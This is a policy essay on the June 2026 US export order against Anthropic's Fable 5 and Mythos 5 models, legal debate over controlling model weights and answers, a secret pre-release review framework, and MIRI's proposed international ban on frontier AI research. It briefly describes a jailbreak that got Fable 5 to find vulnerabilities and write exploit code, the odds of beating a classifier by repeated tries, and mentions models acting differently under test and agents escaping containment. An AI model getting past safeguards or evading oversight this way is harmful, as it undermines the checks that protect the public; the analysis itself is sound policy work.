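In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models. The government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it. An export rule could apply to a model's files, the use of the running model, or the answers it writes, and lawyers disagree about which of these the government can control. A predictor's design insights would mostly reach people as answers, so the rules on answers matter most here.

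### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

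At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

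HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the four kinds of transfer that needed a licence: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The last is called a deemed export, and it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

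American customers did not need a licence, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone that night.

The department had used such letters before, but much more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says it regularly sends them to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and does not publish them. The letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the letters also need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that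 no such review took place before the order to Anthropic.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

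Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that if the government applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new frontier model.

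Anthropic gave more detail after reviewing the evidence with officials and with Amazon, whose researchers had found the technique. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

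The comparison is good evidence against the claim that the jailbreak gave attackers something new, although Anthropic ran it itself. It does less to address the worry that someone might later find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most of the cyber abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic said nobody had found one but somebody probably would eventually.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. An attacker could still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says that the answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps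 Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks.

Some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. The government could have answered these suspicions by publishing its evidence, but it kept even the letter private.

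### The easing, the withdrawal and the lawsuit

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. In an 18 June letter to the department, posted by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could choose who received Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

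At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day. According to the Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of these and future models, and report malicious activity. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The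 order therefore still gives the government leverage over models Anthropic has not yet built.

The only lawsuit came from a customer, Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, as Stanciuc reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a company that falls behind in AI development cannot catch up later. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers.

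The withdrawal removed most of Legion's reason to sue, and the company voluntarily dropped the case, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (7 July 2026). As with Morland's article and Fouchier's paper, the restriction ended before a court settled whether it was lawful.

### Controlling the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself and can be sent abroad as a file.

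The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of some advanced models on the Commerce Department's control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have held back American innovation. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. In June 2026 the department was therefore not enforcing any list entry for weights.

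Such an entry would not have stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5 anyway, because they send questions and get answers over the internet while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The rule would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein points out that they could include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

Controlling a predictor's weights would still be useful, because a foreign government with its own copy could remove the guardrail and ask anything without leaving a record at the company. But the control would not stop a foreign customer from asking design questions through an ordinary account.

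### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter covered the running model as well as its files. He cited two legal provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with military uses. That provision lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

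The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second choice odd. A ban on customers with links to Chinese or Russian intelligence might be justifiable, but the order also stopped Canadian programmers from using the model to build legal software.

A more basic question is whether a customer who uses a model receives an export. Inside the United States, a deemed export happens only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 customer never sees the model's weights, code or architecture. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if the customer received no technology or source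 code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June.

The government could reply that access lets people copy a model indirectly through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously recover something like the source code this way, yet under the EAR giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, giving a foreigner access to a model should not be a deemed export just because they could laboriously distil it. The comparison weakens as distillation gets easier. If a few thousand questions were enough to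 reproduce most of a model's ability, letting someone ask them would be close to handing over the model.

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review finds this plausible, but millions of people could use Fable 5 without receiving a copy, so a court might have held that Anthropic had disseminated a service rather than software.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. The bill does not prove this, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law, and it was still pending at the end of June.

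Controlling access would be the most effective way to keep a predictor's answers from foreigners, because it blocks their questions however they word them. It also blocks many harmless questions, and in June 2026 it cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign.

### When an answer counts as an export

An export rule could instead apply to a model's individual answers. Existing law already covers some of these answers, according to *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article by researchers who worked on the Law Reform Institute's tests of AI models.

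Under the EAR, "technology" includes information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. The arms export rules (ITAR), which once covered encryption software, similarly define "technical data" as information needed to design, produce or operate weapons and other military equipment. Both definitions depend on what the information is for, and neither requires a human author. The plan of a missile guidance system is technical data whether an engineer drew it or a chatbot generated it.

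Like Restricted Data, export-controlled information falls under the rules even if no official has read it and a private company produced it with its own money. But export rules apply only to transfers abroad or to foreign persons, so one American can normally give the information to another.

The word "necessary" limits the definition. If export rules controlled a particular pump, the one seal design that lets it hold pressure would be necessary for producing the pump. General advice on choosing plastics would be helpful but not necessary. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required" where the Act uses "necessary", and that Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary or required for making. Many of a predictor's answers would likewise improve someone's chances of success without being necessary.

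The Law Reform Institute tested whether ordinary chatbots already produce controlled information. It worked with a specialist who had analysed for the State Department which items the arms rules cover. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of equipment on the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

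The test shows that such answers exist but does not measure how often they occur. Nobody built anything from the answers to test their accuracy. The institute did not name the categories, to avoid helping people get around the rules, so outsiders cannot check the specialist's judgement. However, a determined user who tried jailbreaks would probably have obtained more.

#### Who the exporter is

If a chatbot's answer is an export, someone must be legally responsible for it. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control the sending of the item. If an engineer emails a drawing abroad, she or her employer is the exporter. But a man in another country who gets the same drawing from an American chatbot is the recipient, so he cannot also be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the best candidate is the company that developed the model,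 runs it and gave him access. That reasoning works for companies that keep their weights private, but it is much less clear who the exporter is when someone downloads a public model and runs it at home.

Civil penalties for export violations, unlike the criminal penalties for disclosing Restricted Data, do not depend on intent. A company could therefore owe a civil penalty if its model gave controlled radar technology to a foreign customer, even if the customer had tricked the model into answering or no employee had read the answer.

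#### When the published exclusion fails

Companies could often use the published exclusion as a defence, since models learn mostly from public text and an answer that repeats a public manual is as exempt as the manual. Just Security gives three reasons this defence may fail.

First, a model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce information that no source contains. The government argued something similar against Morland in 1979. Here too, how much a combination adds depends on how easily an expert could have made it. The export agencies have not issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, so companies do not know how much a combination must add before it no longer counts as public.

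Second, public text does not always meet the legal test for exemption. The arms rules exempt only text released through certain channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that scientists ordinarily publish. The EAR also exempt text on any website that the public can read and share freely. Text from such a site could therefore be exempt under the EAR but controlled under the arms rules.

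The third is that a private reply to one customer does not count as published, even if anyone can use the chatbot. This would cover most of a predictor's business, since customers pay for answers that other people do not have.

#### Checking answers one at a time

To comply, a company would also have to know who was asking and from where. In an example from Just Security, the same answer needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and is forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Customers can lie about their nationality and hide their location. Classifying a technical text normally takes an expert hours.

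The company could block every topic that the export rules touch, but these include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. Foreign customers could then turn to Chinese models from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which do not face comparable restrictions. Just Security therefore recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that no filter will catch everything, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers before it penalises American ones. This is reasonable, but somebody must still decide which technologies are most sensitive, and the most important answers may concern technologies that officials have not thought of.

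A company could control what its few thousand employees learn more easily than it could vet the public, for example by logging their questions. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, who may use internal models that are stronger than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Universities and defence contractors already handle similar risks with technology control plans, which include staff screening, access logs and secure computers. A company running a predictor could use the same controls for its researchers, who would probably see the most valuable design insights first.

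#### Whether answers could justify the June order

Rozenshtein thinks the government was clearly trying in June to control certain answers, such as those that might help foreign hackers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this theory supports the order. Lutnick's letter named two models but did not mention individual answers or any controlled item that those answers would help someone develop. The models had also not yet written most of the answers the order was supposed to stop, so a foreign customer had only potential access to them, which BIS says is not a release.

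The government could still call the ban a precaution. Rozenshtein says this argument depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. An order restricting particular kinds of answers would fit the definition of technology better. It would still face a First Amendment challenge, because a court held in Junger's case that even source code is protected speech.

### Does any control list name AI agents?

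Just Security's argument about answers works only if the information concerns a controlled item. The legal analyses of the June order do not identify any entry for AI agents on the Commerce Department's list. According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The definition of technology in the Export Administration Regulations does mention "models", but it has included that word since at least 1996.

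Without a control-list entry for agents, a design insight that makes agents better at planning does not count as information needed to develop a controlled item, so an American company could normally send it to a customer abroad without a licence. Design insights fall outside Restricted Data for much the same reason.

Some insights would still fall under other entries. Information about an agent that steers a missile could be technical data because of the missile. Rozenshtein suggests that equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks are controlled items, so an insight that made agents better at breaking into computers might be controlled as well. But an agent that is good at finding flaws in other people's programs is also good at debugging its owner's, so it would be hard to show that an insight behind both abilities was necessary for the attack software in particular.

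The department could add an entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use its holding category, 0Y521, to publish technical thresholds for the AI models that concern it. If BIS listed highly capable agents there, together with the technology for developing them, a private answer about how to build one could need a licence. The drafters would have trouble deciding which information to include, much as Congress did in 1946, because most research on language models is somewhat useful to people who build agents. Open papers would remain exempt, so the controls would affect companies' internal research and private services such as a predictor.

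The department also does not always need a list entry before it acts. Export controls did not restrict access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 until the letter arrived. Another letter could name a predictor and forbid its owner to answer foreigners' questions about agent design. That letter would bind only the company that received it, so a rival could keep selling similar answers until it received its own letter. The first company would have to work out which questions were about agent design or shut down the whole service, as Anthropic did.

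### The August 2026 review framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, also directed officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. A Just Security essay on the order argues that the president could not have made such reviews compulsory without a law authorizing them, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

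Officials presented the framework at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. The government decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes what people familiar with it have disclosed:

- It covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but someone familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
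- Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify and may use classified tests to do so.
- A company can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release.
- During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees may have only limited use of it.
- Models with public weights appear to be outside the framework.

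The framework uses Lutnick's June term, "trusted partners", for its favoured customers, and the list of them is also private. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Kessler gave this view some support in July, when a congressman asked him what would make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June order may therefore have had its largest effect as a threat after its withdrawal.

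The three restrictions compare as follows:

| Fact | The June order | Existing export rules applied to answers | The August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The department sees a risk that the models will reach foreign military intelligence | An answer contains information necessary for a controlled item | A closed-source model seems advanced and risky enough |
| Decision | The Commerce Secretary, three days after release | The company, before it sends each answer | The NSA director selects models; several officials review them before release |
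| Reach | Anthropic | Whoever controls the sending of the answer | Companies that agree to take part |
| Forbidden act | Giving foreigners either model without a licence | Giving a foreign person the answer without a licence | None in law |
| End | A new letter from the department | The information becomes public, or the item comes off the list | A review of up to 30 days |
| Capacity | Two models | Every answer on paper; a few a day for each expert | Unknown |

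The framework could cover a strong predictor that a company kept closed. Before customers used it, officials could ask it sample questions about agent design to learn what kind of insights it gives. But nothing disclosed about the framework suggests that officials would later check individual answers to customers' questions. The limit on employees could matter more, because researchers who could not question their own predictor for a month could not collect design insights from it during that time, although they might have collected plenty while building it.

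Critics object mainly to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, said a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval.

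According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still had not released the order's text on 13 October, and outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put a civilian-led federal body in charge of overseeing frontier AI. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-sponsor, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

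## Proposals to restrict research on AI algorithms and agents

American secrecy law and export controls do not name AI agents, so a government that wanted to keep design insights from spreading would probably need new rules. The most detailed draft of such rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that companies will soon build artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

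### Why limits on computing power would not be enough

The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

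These limits would weaken every year if research continued. By one estimate, better algorithms divide the number of operations needed for a given ability by three each year. After three years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵, and inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip to keep the same degree of control. Eventually they would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

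### Article VIII and the born-secret rule

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It lists four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they significantly raise its abilities or sharply cut the computing power it needs
- ways of training AI on scattered computers, outside the monitored facilities
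- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would have a division that classified restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The division could propose new boundaries as the field changed. In an emergency, the body's director could change the boundaries at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, both approved it.

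Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting information before anyone produces it. They conclude that the new body must be able to decide day to day where the boundary lies, because private companies can create Restricted Data by accident. They also cite deemed exports, secrecy orders on patents and the old arms-export rules on encryption. They say these precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it works, and the encryption rules are a good reason for that caution.

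Article VIII goes further than the nuclear rule, which forbids private inventors from sharing a discovery but not from making one. Under Article VIII, an AI researcher could break the law just by running an experiment.

Someone who accidentally made a restricted discovery could report it through a secure national channel, and the national agency would share the report with the international research division. The draft also requires the international body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The two countries best placed to build superintelligence would therefore learn of every dangerous discovery that anyone reported. Both would have promised not to use these discoveries, and each would rely mainly on inspections and its own spies to check that the other kept the promise.

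### Would a predictor's answer count as research?

The draft defines twenty terms but not "research", which normally means something people do on purpose. A customer who asks a predictor for a much cheaper way to train a general-purpose model is therefore probably doing restricted research with a new tool. The company that sold her the answer has probably assisted her, and each country would have to prevent prohibited research by "any entity" in its territory.

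The answer is less clear if she wanted something else. Suppose she asks only whether a training method is safe, and the explanation shows that it also halves the cost of training. This resembles the "inadvertent discoveries" that people should report under the draft, but the company can report it only if someone notices.

The exemption for specific applications has a similar problem. The gardener asked about irrigation, but the explanation she received applies to agents in general. An official would allow the exchange based on her question alone, but might not after reading the explanation.

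Insights about agents also fit the draft's list less well than insights about training. Many agents get part of their ability from ordinary software around a trained model, such as a loop that lets the model check its work and try again. The draft's definition of the methods used to create leading models excludes techniques that do not change a trained model's weights, and the four listed kinds of research concern only training and chips. The general clause is broad enough to cover a better loop, and according to the drafters' notes, the ban should include algorithms for running a trained model. But a company could still argue in good faith that the text allowed its loop.

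The limits on computing power might settle the matter sooner. Nobody could legally train a new predictor on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, though a company could still adapt an existing model using up to 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing AI systems did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence just by running. They warned that if such systems appeared before an agreement, governments would also have to control the use of models, by more invasive means. A year later, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers devised training methods on their own, an early sign of this problem.

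### What inspectors could detect

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), one of the drafters, examined how governments could check that others were obeying such a ban, but left open which research it should cover. He considered three kinds of violator: secret state projects, known AI companies, and academics or small groups working independently. He listed 28 measures, some of which only help to prevent violations.

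| Target | Measures | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations | Small groups of chips leave few physical traces |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of research plans and papers | Reviewers struggle to predict what research will lead to |
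| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, classifiers that read what models write | No effect on chips that inspectors don't know about |
| Dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing or securing AI systems that can do AI research | Company security would probably fail against a determined state |

Inspectors would have trouble finding small experiments. According to a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, researchers developed about half of the models' algorithmic improvements with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight is half the number that would trigger monitoring under the 2025 draft, and Scher knows of no way to find every such group of chips in the world. But ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones, so people trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to spot.

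He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. He cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He prefers automated checks for organisations that cooperate, with a human called in only when the checks find something suspicious. Inspectors could also examine training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, so a secret group that found a better algorithm could not use it in the largest data centres without revealing it.

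Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. If growth in efficiency slowed in proportion to effort, which is a strong assumption, cutting effort to 10% would shrink the yearly gain from threefold to about 12%. An agreement could probably tolerate that rate for a long time, but a single large breakthrough would do more damage than years of slow progress.

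The measure most relevant to a predictor is a classifier that checks all of a model's inputs and outputs for restricted research. Many AI companies already use such classifiers to enforce other bans. Scher thinks they could add AI research without much difficulty, but would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring missed nothing. Users can disguise their questions. Running a model also takes few chips, so a copy of the predictor could run on an undeclared server and would not be monitored at all.

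Governments could instead try to stop anyone from building an AI system capable of AI research. Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring models to score low on tests of AI research skill. A strong predictor would probably score too high, so this rule would ban the predictor itself. However, evaluators cannot yet determine the upper limit of a model's abilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

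Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and better AI would make them harder to detect. A secret project now needs skilled people, who can inform on it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. Governments could interview many of these people and notice if they changed jobs. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs mainly chips, and inspectors lose most of their potential informants.

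### Which restrictions American courts might accept

The United States would need domestic laws to carry out such an agreement. Mark and Scher examined two options. The government could classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, or it could require companies to get a licence before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine.

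They think classification would be harder to defend in court. Labelling research secret does not by itself restrain a publisher, so the constitutional test would come when the government asked a judge to block a particular publication. In 1979 the government could cite the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent lets a judge block publication over a speculative risk, even of extinction. The government could now cite the 2026 cyberattacks by agents that escaped containment, but those fall far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

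The two authors also think courts would probably find that the First Amendment protects training algorithms, most strongly in universities, because people write these algorithms and discuss them with each other. They think courts would probably not extend that protection to model weights, because nobody uses billions of weights to express an idea.

A licensing system would be more likely to survive in court if the law set clear standards and quick deadlines, let companies go to court, and made the government justify each refusal. Judges have often upheld rules that target what software does, but a rule that targets a topic faces a stricter test, under which the government must show a compelling need and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes pass even this test. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government bar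 a human rights group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent.

A law that barred a predictor from answering questions about agent design would single out a topic, so a court would probably apply the stricter test. The government would then have to explain why blocking only the dangerous answers would not be enough. Requiring the company to filter answers before delivery might still be easier to defend than silencing a customer afterwards. On Mark and Scher's reasoning, the protection belongs to the machine's user, who has not yet expressed anything with an answer they haven't received. But the customer could claim a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has protected even for foreign propaganda.

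A president could not impose either option by order alone. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and no agency has such permission for AI research. President Biden based a 2023 order on AI partly on the Defense Production Act, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher consider it too weak a basis for restricting research. The Commerce Department used a different legal approach in its June 2026 export letter to Anthropic, but no court tested it.

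Congress would also have to let the new agency act quickly. A major federal rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, public comment for 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90. Getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take over 200 days. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by almost half in 200 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this procedure. The exemption would also remove the opportunities for outsiders to object to a badly drafted rule, which is a serious drawback if the rule restricts what scientists may publish.

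### Secrecy without a law

Some AI researchers have kept their results secret though no law required it. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, announced that most of its new research would stay internal unless someone decided to release a particular result. He worried that ideas for making AI safe could also help people build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted his researchers to think without stopping to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

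Two years later MIRI's leaders said that the main research effort behind this policy had largely failed, and they stopped prioritising it. Since most of the work was never public, outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading. According to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI shifted its focus towards policy and public communication from mid-2023. It now argues for rules that would bind everyone, having earlier relied on keeping its own work secret.

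Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal rules for handling dangerous information in July 2022, a few months after it was set up. Each project was to be secret (known only to named people), private (shared only within the company) or public. The following year Conjecture turned to a research plan it called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems whose reasoning people could follow. As with MIRI, outsiders cannot easily tell what the rules achieved. Such rules bind only the group that adopts them, and both groups were small.

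The large AI companies keep far more secrets, mainly for commercial reasons. Fist, Khan and colleagues recall in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published details of the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no such details and cited competition and safety as reasons.

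Commercial secrecy may slow the spread of design insights, but Scher estimates that the open-source community is perhaps only several months behind the frontier. He also notes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, which makes it hard to protect. An employee can remember it and take it to a new job. Companies also keep secrets to protect profits, so they may publish a dangerous result if it gives rivals no advantage.

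| Fact | Article VIII | Licence for a model | Voluntary secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research would advance superintelligence or weaken inspections | A company wants to train or release a model | Staff think a result is dangerous or valuable |
| Decision | An international body draws the lines; each country enforces them | An agency, before training or release | The organisation, before publication |
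| Reach | Everyone in the countries that join | AI developers under US law | Staff and partners |
| Forbidden act | Doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research | Training or releasing the model without a licence | Telling outsiders |
| End | The body redraws the line or the coalition ends the halt | The agency grants the licence | The organisation publishes, or someone leaks |
| Capacity | Unknown; relies heavily on automated checks | One model at a time | Whatever staff recognise as sensitive |

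### The case against restricting research

Nuclear law gives officials three fairly concrete subjects to recognise, but nobody can measure how far a given result goes "toward ASI". Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and that their definition of AI may be too broad because it could include a spellchecker. They also want penalties heavy enough to deter, and in a footnote they suggest that countries consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A vague rule with severe penalties would lead careful researchers to abandon lawful work close to what it bans, while the secret projects it was meant to stop continued.

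Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance. If an approved project turned out to be dangerous, the authority that approved it would be at fault. This would reassure honest scientists but also give the authority a reason to refuse any doubtful project.

The restrictions could also block research that would make AI safer. The drafters suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have had years of successful results, but those researchers need new training methods and capable models to test them on. Small experiments would be well within the limits on computing power. A half-hour run like those in Chen and colleagues' study, even on an H100 at full speed, takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/5,000 of the level that requires monitoring. Above that level, researchers could use only training methods on an approved list, so it might be impossible to build Bengio's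 Scientist AI at full strength.

The drafters accept that the world would lose useful AI, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that safety research needs frontier models to make progress, could reasonably disagree.

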